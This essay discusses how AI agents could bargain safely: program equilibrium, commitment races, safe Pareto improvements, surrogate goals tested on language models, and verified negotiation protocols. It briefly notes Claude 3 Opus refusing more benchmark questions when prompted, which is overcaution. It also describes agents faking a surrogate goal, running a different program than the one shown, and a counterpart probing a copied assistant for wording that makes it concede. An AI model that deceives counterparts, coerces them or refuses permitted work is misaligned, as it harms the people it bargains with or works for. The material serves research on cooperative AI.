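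Asking people whether they were happy with the negotiation would not reliably expose such tactics. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports a user study in which a warmer AI got better ratings. A more transparent AI raised the negotiation score in a low-stakes task, but people felt they had achieved less. A principal who wants to avoid manipulation could instead compare each deal with what the person could have got elsewhere, and could also keep offers open overnight so that a tired person can rest and ask a colleague before deciding.

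## What verifiable commitments add

What agents could achieve by inspecting each other's decision rules is a yardstick for the mechanisms that do without such checks.

### Programs that read each other

The idea of committing to a conditional choice is older than AI agents. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which only one player at a time could make its move depend on the other's. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a model in which both players can do so. Each submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. The two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

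In the claim-or-yield game, both agents could submit this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, share. Otherwise, claim." Two agents with this rule get 2 each. If B submits anything else, A claims, and B can get at most 0, by yielding. Neither has a reason to change its program, even if they never meet again and nobody keeps a record. Direct reciprocity needed a 71% chance of another round to get the same result.

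The rule is brittle, because a single extra comma in B's copy makes both agents claim and get −3. A milder fallback is to claim 40% of the time when the programs differ. A mismatch then leaves each agent with 1.2 on average, and an agent that deliberately departs from the rule can't get more than that. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another remedy, a program that shares with a small probability and otherwise simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. The small chance of sharing stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

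Agents that can read each other's code still need a way to choose between deals. With the milder fallback, a pair of programs that gives A 2.5 and B 1.5 is as stable as one that gives each 2, because both agents still get more than 1.2.

### What has to be checkable

Reading A's program helps B only if that program makes A's moves. A could show B a sharing rule while running a different program, and B can't detect this by studying the copy it received. Even if A runs the program it showed, the program may not control A's actions. For example, it could output "yield" while other software on A's side keeps the hold on the 11:00 slot. B also needs to know that A's principal can't replace or override the program after B has committed.

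A language-model agent's "program" includes the model's weights, its prompt, its tools and the code that connects them. B could confirm that A runs the same model and prompt. If the models or prompts differ, nobody can yet tell from A's weights how it will respond to a particular demand. DiGiovanni lists tools that agents might develop for this, including interpretability methods that make commitments visible, and code around the model that keeps an agent's demands separate from its rules for renegotiating them.

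Both sides could instead submit their programs to a server that runs them and carries out the result. That would settle which program acts and prevent late changes, but both would have to trust whoever runs the server. The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests that two advanced systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to follow their treaty. Each system would still have to check that the successor had that goal.

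### The race to commit

DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, published in June 2026, starts before the agents exchange any demands. In this first phase, each agent can do three kinds of things:

- bind itself to limits on how it will bargain, such as never accepting less than 50%;
- open or close channels through which it learns what the other has committed to;
- prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

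The phase ends when each side knows the single program the other has chosen. The programs then report their demands and what they will do if those demands are incompatible.

In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it demands at least half and fights if Bob refuses. This gives Bob a reason not to use a program that can be proved to give in.

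Bob may even have a reason not to look at what Alice has done. Suppose he can look up Alice's program on a server before choosing his own. Alice can add a clause that demands more if he does, since an agent that looks first probably means to adapt. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains that looking removes the risk of a clash but may get Bob a worse deal than committing blind. Alice can likewise demand more from any program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with hers.

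DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same. This danger is known as a *commitment race*, and it depends on how quickly the agents commit and verify. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent becomes ready to commit at a random moment within the same hour and needs six minutes to verify what the other has done. Both will commit before seeing the other's commitment 19% of the time. If verification takes one minute, this falls to about 3%. But the first to commit gets the better deal, so both have a reason to hurry. If both commit within the first minute, even one-minute verification is always too slow to prevent a clash.

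In effect, the agents are playing the claim-or-yield game one step earlier, with "commit to a high demand" as the claim. DiGiovanni argues only that the ability to make conditional commitments does not rule out such clashes, not that they are inevitable.

DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It covers two agents at a time, so it leaves out reputation. It also leaves out developers' choices about whether to train agents to be cooperative. The model therefore omits much of what restrains agents that cannot verify each other. DiGiovanni expects private information to make little difference to which remedies look most promising, but he gives no argument for this. In his favour, a remedy that makes fights less destructive helps regardless of what caused the fight. However, some of these remedies require each side to know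 the other's strength, which is often what they are hiding.

### Making a clash less destructive

The remedies DiGiovanni has in mind are *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain so that every party does at least as well as it would have without the change, no matter how they would have bargained. The parties do not have to agree on what split is fair.

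One version replaces a real fight with a simulated one. Suppose both agents in the claim-or-yield game add this clause to their programs: "If your program also has this clause and we both claim, a coin toss decides who gets the prize." If each still claims 40% of the time, they still clash in 16% of encounters. But each now gets an average of 2 from a clash instead of −3, which raises each agent's average payoff across all encounters from 1.2 to 2.0.

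However, an agent protected by the clause may start claiming more. If A always claims while B still claims 40% of the time, A averages 3.2 and B only 0.8, so B would have done better without the clause. B could respond by always claiming too, which is harmless when both agents have the clause. But each would then fight in 40% of its encounters with agents without it.

B should therefore accept the clause only if A would have made the same demands had B refused, a condition DiGiovanni calls *participation independence*. To check this, B has to know how A's program would have behaved in a situation that never arises, which is harder than checking what the program does. B can't learn this directly from any record of past conduct.

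*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. Each agent then ends up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the other side's demands. In the claim-or-yield game, that would raise the worst outcome from −3 to 0. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, can check each other's hypothetical behaviour, and do not expect those who opt out to bargain harder against them. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the protection unconditionally, which encourages exploitation.

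The agents might also disagree about which clause to adopt. A stronger party could insist on a coin weighted in its favour, which would reopen the dispute over shares. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent may also opt out to signal that it is aggressive, much as a firm might fight a price war to look tough.

Some verifiable commitments may not require agents to read each other's programs in advance. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check only afterwards. It gives efficient methods for deciding whether a safe improvement exists under some kinds of these commitments, but shows that the problem is computationally hard for others.

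### A harmless target for threats

A *surrogate goal* is a safe Pareto improvement aimed at threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a business dispute. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business. Bob can prepare for this as follows:

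1. He picks an event that does him no harm and costs Alice about as much as the adverts, such as Alice burning $100 of her own money.
2. He makes his agent care about preventing that event as much as it cares about preventing the adverts.
3. He lets Alice verify that the agent really has this goal.
4. Alice can now threaten to burn her money, and the agent is as likely to give in as it would have been before.
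5. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the market is worth $300 to either of them, the adverts would cost Bob $500, and his agent gives in 60% of the time. To give Alice a reason to switch, Bob makes the agent respond to a threat to burn $90 as it would to a threat to run $100 of adverts.

| | Alice threatens adverts | Alice threatens to burn money |
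|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (60%) | Bob loses $300, Alice gains $300 | Bob loses $300, Alice gains $300 |
| Agent refuses (40%) | Bob loses $500, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $90 |
| Average for Bob | −$380 | −$180 |
| Average for Alice | +$140 | +$144 |

The surrogate goal more than halves Bob's expected loss, and Alice does slightly better too. Alice still drives Bob out of the market 60% of the time. The goal reduces the harm from carried-out threats but doesn't make coercion less profitable.

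Alice has good reason to doubt that the goal is real. Bob doesn't mind if she burns her money, so he would gain by using an agent that pretends to care about it and then always refuses. Against such an agent, she would burn $90 for nothing. With these numbers, she should switch from adverts to burning money only if she is at least 98% sure that the goal is genuine. If Bob offered her a bigger discount, so that burning $50 worked as well as $100 of adverts, she would still have to be about 90% sure. Bob could claim the goal was genuine even if it weren't, so he needs a way to let her inspect the agent.

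When the agent gets its surrogate goal also matters. If Bob gives his agent the goal and then decides how tough it should be, he may be tempted to make it refuse everything, since refusals no longer hurt him. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before anyone makes other bargaining commitments, and then chooses its own demands.

### Surrogate goals in language models

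Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether language models can adopt such a goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model could only give in or refuse. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat.

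They tried four methods:

- *Prompting* explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
- The *three-step method* asked the model whether a message contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.
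- The fourth method was the same, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model makes the final decision in a fresh conversation, without the information that the original threat was a harmless surrogate. A model with that information may be less likely to give in, because no real harm will follow.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to the two kinds of threat. The three-step method did almost as well, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models tested.

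The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The model should have behaved in these as it did before. The three-step method shifted its choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 points. Prompting shifted them by a little over 5 points when the model could reason first and by more than 10 when it could not. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 did as well on them as before.

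These results come from old models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and it refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. They also had to adjust their prompts first, because some models never gave in to any threat and others gave in as readily to a pointless threat as to a real one. The experiment shows that a developer can make two responses match, but it provides little evidence of how agents respond to threats by default.

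It also tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The scheme depends on that decision. The three-step method may have an advantage here, because its steps are in ordinary code, which a counterpart could inspect much more easily than a goal trained into a model's weights.

### Contracts, mediators and protocols

Agents may not need to read each other's code if a third party can enforce a deal between them. Mediators and contracts did best in the *CoopEval* games, but the researchers' software carried out every plan and collected every payment.

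Outside an experiment, somebody has to enforce the commitments. Suppose both agents in the claim-or-yield game leave a deposit of 3 with a third party, and an agent that claims against a sharer forfeits it. Claiming against a sharer then brings 4 − 3 = 1, while sharing brings 2, so sharing is the better choice even between strangers in a one-off deal. The third party has to see who claimed, and both agents have to trust it not to keep the deposits. Each deposit also has to exceed half the prize, which is easy to arrange for a snowboard but close to impossible for a territory. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that power-sharing deals between states would need much stronger enforcement than exists today, and that even private contracts over future income might be unenforceable.

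A program on a blockchain can release a deposit without a human holding it, but it controls only what is on the blockchain. It cannot check by itself whether a seller shipped the snowboard.

Some useful checks need no enforcer. Drawing lots by announcement fails when agents take turns to speak, but the computer scientist Manuel Blum described a way around this in 1981. A picks heads or tails, adds a long random number, and sends B a scrambled fingerprint of the two, from which B can't work out the choice. B then calls heads or tails openly. A reveals its choice and the number, and B checks that they produce the same fingerprint. B wins if the call was right, and A counts as the loser if it refuses to reveal. The winner claims the prize and the loser yields. Two strangers who agree to this verify only one message, never fight, and get 2 each on average.

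Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose building checks like this into the channels agents already use. Google's Agent2Agent standard, which more than 150 organisations have adopted, specifies how agents find each other and exchange messages, but not how they should negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao add a program that sits between the two agents and checks each message before delivering it. An offer has to carry the right turn number, the shares can't add up to more than the whole, and neither agent can move the deadline. In auctions, bidders first send a fingerprint of their bid and reveal the bid later, so they can't change it after seeing the others'.

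The experiment used two of Meta's Llama models, with 30 negotiations per condition. Two agents divided two goods that they valued differently. Giving each agent the good it preferred was worth 400 points in total, and splitting both goods evenly was worth 300, or 75% as much.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: share of the best total | Spread (standard deviation) | Llama 4 Scout: share of the best total | Spread (standard deviation) |
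|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 10 points | 76% | 9 points |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 15 points | 84% | 7 points |
| Fixed format, messages checked | 78% | 8 points | 83% | 6 points |

These figures leave out negotiations that ended without a deal. Every fixed-format negotiation reached a deal, but so did most of the free conversations (about 97% for the smaller model, after correcting for agreements the software had missed, and 93% for the larger one). Checking the messages made results more consistent but hardly improved the average, which stayed much closer to an even split than to the best deal.

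In the auctions, such checks could confirm that a bid had not changed but not that it was honest. The rules made it best for each bidder to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 auctions and the smaller model's in only one, but the checker passed both models' bids. A third task, in which three agents shared out jobs, succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts.

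Nobody in these tests tried to coerce anyone. One advantage of fixed formats is that an agent restricted to numerical offers cannot include a threat in them. But it could still send the threat by email or carry it out.

### Where a check is hard to replace

The case for binding commitments is clearest in one-off disputes over very large prizes. Reciprocity and reputation don't give an agent enough reason to hold back when the prize is worth more than all its later deals, or when the winner can eliminate the loser. A binding deal can still work in these cases because it does not depend on what either side stands to lose later.

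Verifiable commitments can also help when one side's strength is hidden, which is one of Fearon's two main causes of conflict. A graceful exit or a shared convention might keep the two sides from testing that strength, but A still wouldn't know how much B would lose in a fight. B could prove how much it would lose, but the proof might also expose a weakness that A could exploit in a fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton model devices that let B disclose information on condition that A has committed to a suitable response. For example, B could reveal its private information only to a program that is bound to make a peaceful offer whatever it learns.

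Commitment races are different because verification helps create them. An agent gains little by rushing to make a demand that others can't confirm is binding, but it benefits from being first once they can. So a convention agreed in advance about who yields, or a norm against early commitments, might still be useful even between agents that can read each other's code.

Verification also makes threats more effective. Suppose B would lose 2 by yielding a slot, A threatens a penalty of 6, and B thinks one in five such threats is genuine. B then expects to lose 1.2 by refusing, which is less than 2, so it refuses. If A can prove that it is bound to carry out the threat, B would lose 6 by refusing, so it gives in. An agent that used to bluff now has a reason to bind itself to its threats. B can try to protect itself by refusing to look at proofs of threats, but A may already have committed.

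An agent that opens itself to inspection may reveal more than its promises. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments can require agents to expose their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. An assistant that shows its prompt to prove it will not lie may also reveal the lowest price its principal would accept. A counterpart with a full copy of the assistant could privately bargain against it thousands of times to find wording that makes it concede. The agents could limit this exposure by using a trusted server or a cryptographic proof to establish a single fact, such as whether A's program shares with B's. They would then have to agree on which fact to check, and neither would learn how the other behaves in cases the check did not cover.
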